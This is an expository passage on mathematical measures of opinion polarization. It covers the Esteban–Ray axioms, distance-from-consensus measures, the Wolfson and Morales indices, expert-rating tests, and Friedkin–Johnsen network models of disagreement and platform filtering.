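Both theorems allow a group to be arbitrarily small, even smaller than one person. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol (2025), in *Revisiting the Measurement of Polarization*, argue that this apparently technical assumption is what makes the family of measures so narrow. They rework the 1994 theory for whole people and find that antagonism can take the form p^α f(d), where p is the number of people in one's group and d is distance. The function f converts distance into alienation. It is continuous, starts at zero and never decreases. Their proofs also separate the requirements that Esteban and Ray used together:

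| Requirement | What it means for antagonism |
|---|---|
| Population scaling | It has the form p^α f(d), with α at least 0 |
| Axiom 1: merging two small groups | α is greater than 0 |
| Axiom 2: moving the middle group | f is convex |
| Axiom 3: emptying the middle | α cannot be too large for the chosen f |

Alienation is convex in distance if each extra unit of distance adds at least as much alienation as the one before. Distance and its square both meet this condition, but the square root of distance does not. In the earlier example for Axiom 2, one person moved from 6 to 8, away from the eleven people at 0 and towards the ten people at 10. If alienation were the square root of distance, this move would add 50 to the antagonism with the eleven and remove 64 from the antagonism with the ten, so polarization would fall.

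Whether the measure satisfies Axiom 3 depends on how much alienation grows when distance doubles. If f is convex, alienation at least doubles, and calculations by Crespo and Raventós-Pujol show that this is enough for every α up to about 1.6. The original range of α therefore works for every convex f. Some functions allow a larger α. With squared distance, for example, alienation quadruples, and the axiom holds for α up to about 1.9. When α = 1, any f that never decreases satisfies the axiom.

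Separating the requirements lets researchers drop one that does not suit their subject. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol cite research on linguistic diversity suggesting that alienation hardly increases beyond some distance. A function that levels off is not convex, so it violates Axiom 2, but it can still satisfy the others.

The original Axiom 1 excludes squared distance because it treats people as divisible, so groups can be arbitrarily small. Take squared distance and α = 1, with 100 people at 0, one at 9 and one at 11. Merging the last two at 10 lowers polarization from 2,040,208 to 2,040,000. The squares of 9 and 11 add up to more than twice the square of 10, so the merger reduces the majority's alienation, and the identification between just two people is too small to make up for it. If they start at 9.1 and 10.9 instead, merging raises polarization. With whole people, merging always raises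 polarization if the two groups start close enough together. But if the groups could shrink to a thousandth of a person, they would have to start closer still, and no single distance would be close enough for groups of every size.

The wider family therefore depends on a change to Axiom 1. Crespo and Raventós-Pujol argue that they preserve its spirit, since the old wording would not constrain populations of whole people. But their version is weaker in one respect, because the two small groups may have to be closer together the more heavily the majority outnumbers them. With 10,000 people at 0, the two individuals would have to be within about 0.1 of their midpoint.

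### A ranking that looks wrong

Crespo and Raventós-Pujol also have a practical reason for wanting more measures, which is that the classical formula can put populations in an order that few people would accept. A small case of the same kind as theirs has six people:

| Position | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.9 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Population B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

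In B, the two people in the middle have moved almost all the way to opposite ends. B looks clearly more polarized, with three people near each end and nobody between them, but the classical measure with α = 1 gives it a lower score than A (59.6 versus 64). Squared distance gives the expected order, with 113.9 for B and 96 for A.

In Crespo and Raventós-Pujol's example of this type, the classical measure gives the unexpected order whenever α is at least 0.3, while squared distance gives the expected order for every α up to 1.6. But in a larger example, where many groups gather into two clusters, squared distance gives the expected order only when α is below 1.45, although this cut-off disappears if the clusters are narrow enough.

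The classical measure gives B a low score because the three people near each end do not count as one group. Two identify with each other, and the third, only 0.1 away, identifies with nobody else. Squaring distances makes the long gaps count for more, which outweighs this problem in B but does not remove it. When half of each of two equal camps moved inwards by 0.01, the classical score fell from 0.25 to 0.12, and the score with squared distances falls by just as much. Letting people identify with others nearby, as well as those at exactly the same position, addresses the problem more directly. Esteban and Ray considered such a "window of identification" in 1994, and the smoothing that Duclos and colleagues use to estimate density has a similar effect.

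### Groups that have no place on a line

The classical formula uses positions only to calculate distances, so it is easy to adapt to groups defined by religion, region or ethnicity. Duclos and colleagues replace |yᵢ − yⱼ| with a number for the alienation between two groups. If people distinguish only between their own group and everyone else, all these numbers can be set to 1. With α = 1, two equal groups then score 0.25, three score 0.22 and ten score 0.09, so polarization is highest with two groups and falls as the population splits into more groups.

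The theorems do not carry over as easily. Axiom 1 requires a midpoint where two groups can meet, and Axiom 2 requires a group that can move away from one end exactly as far as it moves towards the other. Duclos and colleagues say they offer the version for social groups without further axiomatic reasoning. Huremović and Ozkes later supplied axioms for networks that justify only α = 1.

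## Can polarization be measured as distance from consensus?

The Esteban–Ray measure adds up antagonism between pairs of people. Aranda and colleagues start from agreement instead and ask how much opinions would have to move to get there. Their measure, Minimal Effort to Consensus, is the least total movement that would bring everyone to a single opinion. If nᵢ people hold opinion xᵢ, then meeting at opinion y takes

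effort(y) = Σᵢ nᵢ |xᵢ − y|

and the score is the lowest effort for any y on the scale.

Suppose 20 people are at 0, 30 at 0.8 and 50 at 1. Meeting at 0.5 would take an effort of 10 + 9 + 25 = 44, while meeting at 0.8 would take 16 + 0 + 10 = 26, which is the minimum. Shifting the meeting point slightly to the right means everyone on its left has further to go and everyone on its right has less, so the total stops falling at the median, where the two sides have equal numbers. Here 50 people are at or below 0.8 and 50 are at 1, so any point from 0.8 to 1 gives the same effort of 26.

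Aranda and colleagues prove that this score also tells us how close a population is to the two-camp case. The transport distance between two distributions is the least total movement that turns one into the other. On a scale from 0 to 1,

least effort to consensus = half the number of people − transport distance to two equal camps at 0 and 1

In the example, moving the 30 people at 0.8 to 0 creates two camps of 50. That takes an effort of 24, and 50 − 24 = 26.

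This works because the median opinion, m, splits people into a lower and an upper half of equal size. Someone in the lower half with opinion x is x away from 0 and m − x away from the median, and these distances add up to m. For someone in the upper half, the distances to 1 and to the median add up to 1 − m. The total over everyone is therefore half the number of people, whatever the distribution. The argument requires each person to be on a shortest path from the median to their own end, which is always true on a line but not among rankings.

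### An old number with two meanings

Dividing the least effort by the number of people gives the average distance from the median, a standard measure of dispersion. This average is 1/2 for two camps, 1/4 for an even spread and 0 for consensus. According to *Comparing Polarization Measures* (Esteban and Ray, 2010), Wang and Tsui proposed an index of income polarization in 2000 whose simplest version is the same average divided by the median income.

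Lee and Sobel (2024), in *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index*, measured distance from maximum polarization instead of from consensus. Their index is 1 − 2W, where W is the transport distance per person to two equal camps at the ends of the scale. By the theorem above, the index equals twice the least effort per person needed to reach consensus.

When the two halves of an even spread gather at 0.25 and 0.75, variance falls, but least effort stays at 1/4 because people who move towards the centre cancel out those who move away from it. A second version of Lee and Sobel's index squares each person's distance to their end of the scale, takes the square root of the average, multiplies it by √2 and subtracts the result from 1. This version rises when the halves gather, from 0.59 to 0.65.

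However, the second version no longer measures distance from consensus. It gives 0 if everyone is at one end of the scale but 0.29 if everyone is at the midpoint. Lee and Sobel defend this sensitivity to location by citing research that found extreme opinions more stable than moderate ones. But a population in which everyone is neutral is not divided, even if its opinions may be more likely to change.

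The two versions can also rank real populations differently. Lee and Sobel applied them to a survey that asked people in 11 countries to rate, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed that governments should make Covid-19 vaccination mandatory. The United States and the United Kingdom were the most polarized on both versions. France was more polarized than China on the first version but less polarized on the second, partly because Chinese answers clustered more strongly on both sides of the median.

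### Adding group size

The general version of Minimal Effort to Consensus has two exponents, both at least 1:

effort(y) = Σᵢ nᵢ^a |xᵢ − y|^b

A distance exponent b above 1 makes effort grow faster than the distance moved. Aranda and colleagues argue that a large change of opinion can mean leaving one's group and causes more cognitive dissonance. A size exponent a above 1 gives larger groups extra weight, as identification does in the Esteban–Ray measure. When both exponents are 1, the measure is the plain version above. When a = 1 and b = 2, the best meeting point is the mean, and the least effort is the variance times the number of people.

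The exponents also change which meeting point takes the least effort. With 49 people at 0 and 52 at 1, plain effort is lowest if all 49 adopt the opposite extreme, which Aranda and colleagues consider sociologically doubtful. With both exponents at 2, the best meeting point is 0.53. This point is not a fair compromise, because in a population of two unequal groups, the smaller group always accounts for more of the effort. If 10 people are at 0 and 90 at 1, and b = 2, the minority's share is 9 times the majority's when a = 1 and 81 times when a = 2.

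Only the size exponent determines whether the measure satisfies Esteban and Ray's Axiom 1, under which merging two small, close groups must raise polarization. Aranda and colleagues prove that it does so exactly when a is greater than 1. In the previous section's example, there were four people at 0, one at 9 and one at 11, and the last two then moved to 10. The effect on least effort is:

| Size exponent a | Distance exponent b | Before merger | After merger |
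|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 2 | 135.3 | 133.3 |
| 2 | 1 | 20 | 40 |

The other two axioms hold for all exponents of at least 1. Axiom 3, which limits α to about 1.6 in the Esteban–Ray measure, does not limit the exponent here. The middle group that empties is already at the meeting point and adds nothing to the total effort, so its shrinking does not reduce that total.

On its own, distance from consensus therefore measures dispersion. To measure polarization in the narrower sense, Aranda and colleagues had to add group identification, which is not part of the idea of effort.

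### When moving to an extreme lowers the score

Suppose 40 people are at 0.25 and 60 at 0.75, and both exponents are 2. The least effort is 276.9. If one person moves from 0.75 to 1, it falls to 274.2, although opinions are now further apart. If all 60 move, it rises to 623.1. Aranda and colleagues print 461.5 for this case, which contradicts their formula. They calculate a threshold of about 17.2 people, so at least 18 must move to raise the least effort above 276.9.

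The score falls because the measure squares group sizes. The majority's weight drops from 60², or 3,600, to 59², or 3,481, while the person who left has a weight of only 1. With a size exponent of 1, splitting a group leaves its total weight unchanged, and the same move raises the score from 6.0 to 6.16.

Aranda and colleagues think this agrees with Esteban and Ray's view that small groups contribute little to polarization. Esteban and Ray describe a similar case, in which people gradually leave two inner groups for two outer ones. At first, the society splits from two groups into four, which may reduce tension by making the main division less deep. Polarization should eventually rise, but they think a measure should allow it to fall first.

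In the 40/60 example, however, the score falls almost entirely because the one person no longer holds exactly the same opinion as the other 59, not because they become more extreme. If they move only from 0.75 to 0.751, the score drops to 274.1, slightly lower than if they go all the way to 1. The 1994 Esteban–Ray formula has the same problem. So does least effort with a size exponent of 2, which falls by about half when half of each of two equal camps moves inwards by 0.01. This hardly matters on a scale with five answers, because people who give the same answer form an obvious group.

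The two measures do differ when a group at the centre splits. Suppose 25 people are at 0, 50 at 0.5 and 25 at 1, and then 10 of those in the middle move to 0.4 and another 10 to 0.6. The Esteban–Ray score with α = 0.8 falls by roughly a fifth, but least effort rises for any exponents. Aranda and colleagues propose this rise as a further requirement for polarization measures. This requirement seems less compelling than the original axioms, because the split replaces one cohesive group with three smaller ones without adding to either extreme.

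### Measures that assume two sides

Minimal Effort to Consensus finds the meeting point from the data. Other measures first divide the population into two sides and then compare them.

The economist Michael Wolfson's index came out of a debate in the 1980s about whether the American middle class was shrinking. Lester Thurow, for example, counted households with incomes between 75% and 125% of the median, and found that their share fell from 28.2% in 1967 to 23.7% in 1983. Other researchers used other ranges, and the choice could affect the result. In *Polarization and the Decline of the Middle Class*, Foster and Wolfson (1992) avoided choosing a range by splitting the population at the median. They required a measure of polarization to rise when people move away from the median, and also when incomes within a half become more alike while their average stays the same.

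Wolfson's index is the inequality between the two halves minus the inequality within them. Up to a constant factor, it can be written as

(B − W) / m

where m is the median. B is the part of the mean difference that comes from pairs of people in opposite halves, and W is the part that comes from pairs in the same half. The Gini index adds these two parts, while Wolfson's index subtracts one from the other. For an even spread from 0 to 1, B is 1/4 and W is 1/12, so B − W is 1/6. If the halves gather at 0.25 and 0.75, B stays the same and W disappears, so B − W rises to 1/4. Of the measures so far that reward such gathering, this is one of the few that need no exponent to do it.

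Dividing by the median makes sense for incomes, where it removes the effect of a country's wealth, but not for opinions. Either end of an opinion scale can be labeled 0, yet reversing the scale changes the median and therefore the score. Esteban and Ray use Wang and Tsui's index to illustrate this problem. Three equal groups at 0, 1 and 4 score 4/3, but their mirror image, with groups at 0, 3 and 4, scores 4/9. Using B − W without dividing by the median avoids this problem.

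Splitting at the median also makes the index inconsistent when there are more than two camps. If an evenly spread population gathers into four equally spaced camps, B − W rises from 0.167 to 0.188. If it gathers into three, B − W falls to 0.148, because the median splits the middle camp between the two sides. Esteban and Ray show that the index rises for any even number of camps and falls for any odd number. They attribute this to the index measuring movement towards two poles rather than the formation of groups in general.

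Koudenburg and colleagues object to using the median at all. The person with the median income can reasonably represent the middle class, but the middle ground between two opposing opinions is the neutral point, wherever the median is. Lee and Sobel prefer the median because most researchers agree that polarization is greatest when half the population is at each end.

Morales, Borondo and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Political Polarization*, split at the neutral point. Their index is

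(1 − difference between the two sides' population shares) × (distance between the two sides' average opinions / width of the scale)

With 60% of people at one end and 40% at the other, the Morales index is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. If the sides are equally large and nobody is exactly neutral, the index is twice the least effort per person. The two measures diverge when the neutral point is not the median. Equal camps at 0.6 and 1 need the same effort as equal camps at 0.3 and 0.7, which is 0.2 per person. But the first two camps are on the same side of the neutral point, so the index is 0 for them and 0.4 for the other pair.

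The index does not use the spread within each side, so it gives 0.5 both when opinions are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and when two equal camps are at 0.25 and 0.75. It also leaves out people who are exactly neutral. If 98% of respondents choose the neutral answer and 1% choose each extreme, it gives the maximum score of 1. Morales and colleagues designed the index for continuous opinion estimates, where few people are exactly neutral. It is unsuitable for most survey scales without some rule for neutral answers.

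Their application shows why it helps to look at the two factors separately. They studied more than 16 million Twitter messages about the Venezuelan president Hugo Chávez from the months around his death in 2013. They assigned a small set of influential users to the government or opposition end of the scale, then estimated everyone else's opinion from whom they retweeted. Before Chávez died, the sides were over 0.9 of the maximum distance apart, but the index averaged less than 0.4 because the opposition dominated the conversation. From 12 days after his death, when his successor joined Twitter, the sides were similar in size and the index averaged about 0.9. These figures reflect who took part in the conversation as much as what Venezuelans thought.

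### What do researchers see as polarized?

Koudenburg and colleagues tested measures against human judgment. They asked 60 researchers who study polarization, most of them political scientists, to rate 15 histograms on a scale from 0 to 100. Each histogram showed 100 people's answers on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They excluded two researchers from the analysis who seemed to have misunderstood the task, including one who rated every histogram between 0 and 4.

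Many of the researchers also explained their ratings. Of the 44 whose explanations could be coded, 77% mentioned clustering into groups, 43% extreme opinions, 39% distance between opinions and 16% balance between the groups.

Koudenburg and colleagues then fitted an index to the average ratings. It considers all pairs of people and gives weight only to pairs on opposite sides of the neutral answer:

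index = 1.07 × (% of pairs at 2 and 4) + 1.35 × (% of pairs 3 steps apart) + 1.98 × (% of pairs 4 steps apart)

The two populations they used to argue that the neutral point matters now get clearly different scores. The one whose largest groups are strongly opposed and neutral scores 29, and the one whose largest groups are opposed and in favour scores 51.

The table compares this index with the section's other measures on the five populations used earlier. Effort is calculated from population shares, and Wolfson's index is shown as B − W.

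| Percentage choosing each answer | Plain effort | Effort (a = 2, b = 1.15) | Wolfson | Morales | Expert-based index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus: 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly spread: 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 0.30 | 0.052 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 46 |
| Two camps: 50, 0, 0, 0, 50 | 0.50 | 0.225 | 0.50 | 1 | 100 |
| Moderate camps: 0, 50, 0, 50, 0 | 0.25 | 0.102 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 54 |
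| Lopsided: 70, 15, 8, 4, 3 | 0.14 | 0.010 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 19 |

Plain effort and the Morales index give the even spread a higher score than the moderate camps, and the other three measures reverse that order. Effort with a size exponent of 2 gives the lopsided population a very low score, because the 70% who agree are already at the meeting point. The Esteban–Ray measure with α = 1.6 gives that population a higher score than the even spread.

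On the 15 histograms, the expert-based index typically missed the average rating by 7.6 points. When Koudenburg and colleagues predicted each histogram's rating using weights fitted to the other 14, the typical error rose to 9.6. The typical error was 11.4 for van der Eijk's index, 14.3 for the Esteban–Ray measure with α = 1 and 27.9 for the standard deviation. The comparison disadvantages the Esteban–Ray measure because its units are arbitrary and they did not rescale it to run from 0 to 100.

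The weights are less reliable than these errors suggest. Leaving out just the histogram with large groups at "disagree" and "agree" lowers the weight for pairs at 2 and 4 from 1.07 to 0.63. The index also gives 0 whenever one side of the scale is empty, so a population split equally between "strongly disagree" and "neutral" gets the same score as complete consensus.

Aranda and colleagues reused the ratings but compared only the order of the histograms, so units did not matter. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pairs of histograms that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, adjusted for ties.

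| Measure | Rank correlation with experts |
|---|---|
| Effort (a = 2, b = 1.15) | 0.89 |
| Esteban–Ray, α = 0.8 | 0.89 |
| Plain effort | 0.77 |
| Van der Eijk | 0.67 |
| Esteban–Ray, α = 1.6 | 0.52 |

A correlation of 0.89 means that about 94% of pairs are in the same order, compared with about 88% for plain effort. But Aranda and colleagues chose the exponents 2 and 1.15 to best match these same 15 histograms, and did not report a test on others. Plain effort and van der Eijk's index had no exponents to adjust. The result is therefore weak evidence for these particular exponents. It is good evidence that giving some weight to group size helps match the experts' judgments, since both leading measures do this.

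The ratings are also not fully independent evidence about the test cases, because before the task Koudenburg and colleagues showed the researchers examples of consensus, scored 0, and of two equal camps at the ends, scored 100. The ratings are therefore most informative about the cases in between. A plotting error also shortened one histogram bar from 80 people to 44. The analysis used the bars as shown, and leaving out that histogram hardly changed the fitted weights.

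### How often do the measures disagree?

Fifteen histograms cover few of the possible cases. Aranda and colleagues scored all 2,299,726 distributions of 100 people over five answers. The expert-based index had rank correlations between 0.5 and 0.7 with most of the other measures, the highest being 0.697 with Tastle and Wierman's dissention. The Esteban–Ray measure with α = 1.6 was the outlier, with correlations mostly below 0.4.

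The available evidence suggests that the measures don't agree more in practice, at least for the expert-based index, even though most of these distributions would never turn up in a survey. In *A Polarized Discourse*, Koudenburg and Kashima (2021) asked participants in three studies to guess how ten Australians would answer a question, and calculated the index from each guess. Its ordinary correlation with the standard deviation was about 0.88. If both scores roughly follow bell curves, that corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.68, so the two measures would put about one in six pairs of guesses in opposite orders.

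## How do polarization and disagreement behave on a social network?

People influence those they know, so ties in a network can change the opinions that researchers want to measure. Researchers therefore usually start with a model of influence, let opinions settle and measure the result. The most common choice is the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published in 1990. According to *Dynamics of opinion polarization* (Biondi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2022), it is one of the few models of opinion change that researchers have validated on real groups, though only small and medium-sized ones.

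### Inner and expressed opinions

In this model, each person i has an inner opinion sᵢ, which never changes, and an expressed opinion zᵢ, which does. In every round, people update what they express to an average of their own inner opinion and their friends' expressed opinions:

new zᵢ = (sᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ zⱼ) / (1 + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the strength of the tie between i and j, or 0 if they have none. Expressed opinions eventually settle at values that depend only on the inner opinions and the ties.

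In the chain of friendships Ann–Ben–Cara–Dev from earlier, every tie has weight 1, Ann and Ben have inner opinion 0, and Cara and Dev have inner opinion 1. They end up expressing opinions of 1/7, 2/7, 5/7 and 6/7. Ben's 2/7, for example, is the average of his inner opinion of 0, Ann's 1/7 and Cara's 5/7.

To write this for any network, researchers use the graph Laplacian L, a table with one row and one column per person. For the chain, it is

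```
         Ann   Ben   Cara  Dev
Ann       1    -1     0     0
Ben      -1     2    -1     0
Cara      0    -1     2    -1
Dev       0     0    -1     1
```

The diagonal holds the total weight of each person's ties, and each tie appears elsewhere as a negative entry. Multiplying L by the list of expressed opinions z gives each person's total difference from their friends. For Ben, this is 2 × 2/7 − 1/7 − 5/7 = −2/7. At equilibrium, the update rule says that everyone's expressed opinion plus this total difference equals their inner opinion, so z + Lz = s. Solving for z gives

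z = (I + L)⁻¹ s

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged.

Xu, Bao and Zhang (2021), in *Fast Evaluation for Relevant Quantities of Opinion Dynamics*, collect four quantities that researchers calculate from this equilibrium:

- **Polarization** is the sum of everyone's squared difference from the average expressed opinion.
- **Disagreement** is the sum over all ties of the squared difference between the two people's expressed opinions, times the weight of the tie.
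- **Internal conflict** is the sum of everyone's squared difference between inner and expressed opinion.
- **Controversy** is the sum of all squared expressed opinions.

"Polarization" here is the variance times the number of people, so it measures dispersion. Controversy is poorly suited to a scale from 0 to 1, because a population in which everyone expresses the opinion 1 gets the highest possible score. It makes more sense on a scale from −1 to 1, where it measures distance from neutrality.

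The table compares the chain above with the other chain from earlier, in which all three friendships join people with different inner opinions.

| | Ann–Ben–Cara–Dev | Ann–Cara–Ben–Dev |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed opinions of Ann, Ben, Cara, Dev | 0.14, 0.29, 0.71, 0.86 | 0.29, 0.43, 0.57, 0.71 |
| Polarization | 0.347 | 0.102 |
| Disagreement | 0.224 | 0.184 |
| Internal conflict | 0.204 | 0.531 |
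| Controversy | 1.347 | 1.102 |

When we added up the differences in original opinions across ties, the first chain scored lower, although many people would call it more divided. Once people have influenced each other, the first chain scores higher on both polarization and disagreement. It has only one tie between the camps, but that tie joins two people who still differ by 0.43.

### A sum that no network can change

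The four quantities are closely related. Write zᵀz for the sum of squared expressed opinions. A tie between i and j contributes zᵢ(zᵢ − zⱼ) + zⱼ(zⱼ − zᵢ) = (zᵢ − zⱼ)² to zᵀLz, so zᵀLz is disagreement. Since s − z = Lz at equilibrium, internal conflict is the sum of the squares of Lz. Squaring both sides of s = z + Lz and adding up over everyone then gives

sum of squared inner opinions = controversy + 2 × disagreement + internal conflict

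The left side does not depend on the network. Averaging also leaves the population's mean opinion unchanged when ties are mutual, so we can subtract it from every opinion first. Controversy then becomes polarization:

inner spread = polarization + 2 × disagreement + internal conflict

where the inner spread is the sum of squared differences between inner opinions and their average. In both chains it is 1. Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, call this a conservation law and credit it to an earlier paper. It holds only at equilibrium. *Effects of Stubbornness on Opinion Dynamics* (2022) extends the law to people who hold on to their inner opinions to different degrees, and *Friedkin-Johnsen Model for Opinion Dynamics on Signed Graphs* (2024) extends it to networks with hostile as well as friendly ties.

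Low polarization looks less attractive if people feel stress when they express something other than what they think or differ from their friends. We can measure a person's stress by the squared difference between their expressed and inner opinions, plus the weighted squared differences between their expressed opinion and their friends'. The update rule picks the opinion that minimizes this stress. Adding up everyone's stress counts each tie twice, once for each friend, so the total is internal conflict plus twice disagreement. By the law, polarization plus total stress is constant, so any rewiring that reduces polarization raises total stress by the same amount. In the second chain, polarization is low because people express opinions far from their own.

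### Which ties minimize polarization plus disagreement?

In *Minimizing Polarization and Disagreement in Social Networks*, Musco, Musco and Tsourakakis (2017) ask whether a platform that recommends contacts should connect people who agree or people who disagree. In their smallest example, there are three people with inner opinions 0, 0 and 1, and the platform has one tie of weight 1 to recommend.

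If the tie joins the two who agree, nobody changes what they express. Disagreement is 0, and polarization is (1/3)² + (1/3)² + (2/3)² = 0.667. If it joins one of them to the third person, those two express 1/3 and 2/3, while the person left out still expresses 0. Polarization falls to 0.222 and disagreement rises to 0.111. (The paper's text has these figures right, but its summary table swaps them.)

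Minimizing disagreement alone would favour the first tie, or no ties at all, and leave the population as polarized as it could be. Musco and colleagues therefore minimize the sum of polarization and disagreement, which they call the polarization–disagreement index. This index is 0.667 for the first tie and 0.333 for the second.

The index has a simple formula. Write s̄ and z̄ for the inner and expressed opinions after subtracting the average. Since s̄ = z̄ + Lz̄,

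polarization + disagreement = z̄ᵀz̄ + z̄ᵀLz̄ = z̄ᵀs̄ = s̄ᵀ(I + L)⁻¹s̄

This sum is a quadratic form, so each term multiplies two inner opinions together. It is also a convex function of the tie weights, so an algorithm that makes repeated small improvements will not get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. This is no longer guaranteed if polarization and disagreement are weighted differently, because disagreement alone can rise and then fall as a tie strengthens. In the three-person example, strengthening the tie across the divide from 0 to 0.5 raises disagreement from 0 to 0.125. Strengthening it further brings the two people's opinions closer together and lowers disagreement, to 0.049 at a weight of 4. The sum of polarization and disagreement falls throughout.

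Equal weighting is therefore convenient, but it is hard to justify on other grounds. Polarization is a sum over people and disagreement is a sum over ties, so the balance between them depends on how many ties the network has. *Evaluation and Control of Opinion Polarization and Disagreement* (Li and Zhao, 2021) reviews the subject and gives a version with an adjustable weight on disagreement.

Musco and colleagues also use the formula to show that strengthening a tie lowers the index at a rate equal to the squared difference between the two people's expressed opinions. Adding ties never raises the index, so they fix the total weight and look for the distribution that minimizes the index. Shifting a little weight to the pairs who differ most lowers it. In the three-person example, the best solution splits the third person's tie equally between the two people at 0, which gives an index of 0.267.

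They prove that a sparse network, in which the number of ties is proportional to the number of people, can come as close to the optimum as desired. They then apply the method to two networks of users, 548 from a Twitter debate about the 2013 Delhi election and 556 from Reddit's politics forum. On Twitter, redistributing the same total tie weight lowered the index from 199.84 to 30.113. A sparse version with 3,455 ties, slightly fewer than the original, lowered it to 30.114. On Reddit, they report a fall from 138.02 to 0.0022, a more than 60,000-fold reduction.

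These reductions are doubtful. By the conservation law, the index can't exceed the inner spread, which is at most 137 for 548 people on a scale from 0 to 1. If the original Reddit ties each have weight 1, their total weight of 8,969 can reduce the index by a factor of at most 1 + 2 × 8,969, or about 18,000. One possible explanation is that the starting values include the average opinion, as controversy does. For 556 people who all express 0.5, controversy is 139.

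Musco and colleagues were also surprised to find that the best networks did not split into two blocks and looked closer to random. This is hard to reconcile with their formula for changing a tie. If moving weight towards pairs who differ more always helps, then at the exact optimum every tie must join someone at the lowest expressed opinion to someone at the highest. Their solution for Twitter used 120,000 ties, but a network with ties only between those two groups could have at most 274 × 274, or about 75,000. The computed solution may include many ties with small weights that an exact solution would drop.

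### When a platform hides disagreement

Chitra and Musco study a platform that minimizes only disagreement, because users prefer content they agree with. In their model, opinions settle, and then the platform adjusts the tie weights to reduce disagreement between the opinions people currently express. The two steps repeat until nothing changes. The platform can't change anyone's total tie weight, and it can move only a limited distance from the original network.

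On the same Twitter and Reddit networks, polarization rose by a factor of about 60 on Twitter and 700 on Reddit when the platform could change tie weights by up to half, measured by the square root of the summed squares. Although the platform was trying to reduce disagreement, disagreement also rose on Reddit unless the limit on changes was above 0.7.

A simple model of two camps helps explain both results. Suppose one camp has inner opinion 0 and an equally large one has inner opinion 1, and each person has k ties of weight 1 to the other camp. Ties within a camp make no difference, because they join people who express the same thing. Chitra and Musco show that polarization is then the inner spread divided by (1 + 2k)². If the ties are random, this still holds approximately in large networks, with k as the average number. The other quantities follow in the same way:

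| Ties to the other camp per person | Polarization | 2 × disagreement | Internal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 17% | 83% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 9% | 91% |

Polarization and disagreement are given here as shares of the spread in people's inner opinions. Even a few ties between the camps bring expressed opinions close to consensus, but removing some of those ties quickly undoes this. Chitra and Musco call this state "fragile consensus". Cutting the average from ten ties per person to five more than triples polarization. It also nearly doubles disagreement, because each remaining tie joins people whose opinions are further apart. Disagreement falls only when the average drops below half a tie per person. Polarization and disagreement therefore trade off only when ties between camps are rare,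 although Li and Zhao describe the trade-off as general.

The factors of 60 and 700 therefore partly reflect how little polarization there was to begin with. They also depend on how Chitra and Musco estimated people's opinions. They inferred expressed opinions from the sentiment of users' posts, and calculated inner opinions by running the model backwards. Their results show how the model responds to filtering, but are weaker evidence about how filtering affects real users. Chitra and Musco also found that a small change to the platform's goal largely prevented the rise in polarization, while increasing disagreement by at most 5%.

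In this version of the model, no network can make people more polarized than their inner opinions are, because the other terms of the conservation law are never negative. *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization* (2021) points out the same limit. Filtering can only stop people from moderating each other. Biondi and colleagues show that the limit comes from a simplification that most of this literature makes for mathematical convenience. In the original model, people can differ in how easily others sway them, and influence need not be mutual. Suppose two leaders at 0 and 1 ignore everyone else, and each has a follower with inner opinion 0.5 who repeats the leader's opinion. The followers move to 0 and 1, and the spread doubles from 0.5 to 1.

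However, Biondi and colleagues' broadest results concern measures of distance from neutrality. In one of their examples, three people's opinions move from 0, 0.31 and 1 to 0.8, 0.61 and 1. On a scale from −1 to 1, such a measure counts this as polarization, although the opinions have moved closer together.

### What if nobody has a fixed opinion?

The Friedkin–Johnsen model extends an older one by the statistician Morris DeGroot (1974), in which people have no inner opinion to return to. In each round, each person adopts a weighted average of their friends' opinions, which may also include their own. If the network is connected, everyone generally converges on the same opinion, so variance falls to zero regardless of how the connections are arranged. Exceptions include two people who listen only to each other and swap opinions forever.

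Variance can rise along the way in some networks, but disagreement across ties never does. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, prove this even for people who talk almost exclusively to those who agree with them. They conclude that the model can't explain polarization, so they change it to make people give more weight to views that support their own. If this bias is strong enough, two loosely connected camps move further apart.

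*How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* keeps DeGroot's model but changes the measure of polarization. Many people believe polarization is increasing, but there is less evidence that opinions have moved further apart. The paper takes this as a sign that people perceive groups rather than distances. It calls a measure group-based if its score stays the same when we reverse the scale, add a constant to all opinions or multiply them all by the same number. Variance fails the last condition, while the bimodality coefficient meets all three.

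Another group-based measure is local agreement, the average share of a person's friends who are on the same side of the mean opinion as they are. Take the chain Ann–Cara–Ben–Dev, with starting opinions 0, 1, 0 and 1, and let everyone average their own opinion with their friends':

| Round | Ann | Cara | Ben | Dev | Variance | Local agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0% |
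| 3 | 0.458 | 0.472 | 0.528 | 0.542 | 0.001 | 75% |

After three rounds, the variance has almost disappeared, but opinions form two groups, with Ann and Cara below the mean and Ben and Dev above it. Ann and Cara started at opposite extremes, so the groups come from positions in the chain rather than from starting opinions.

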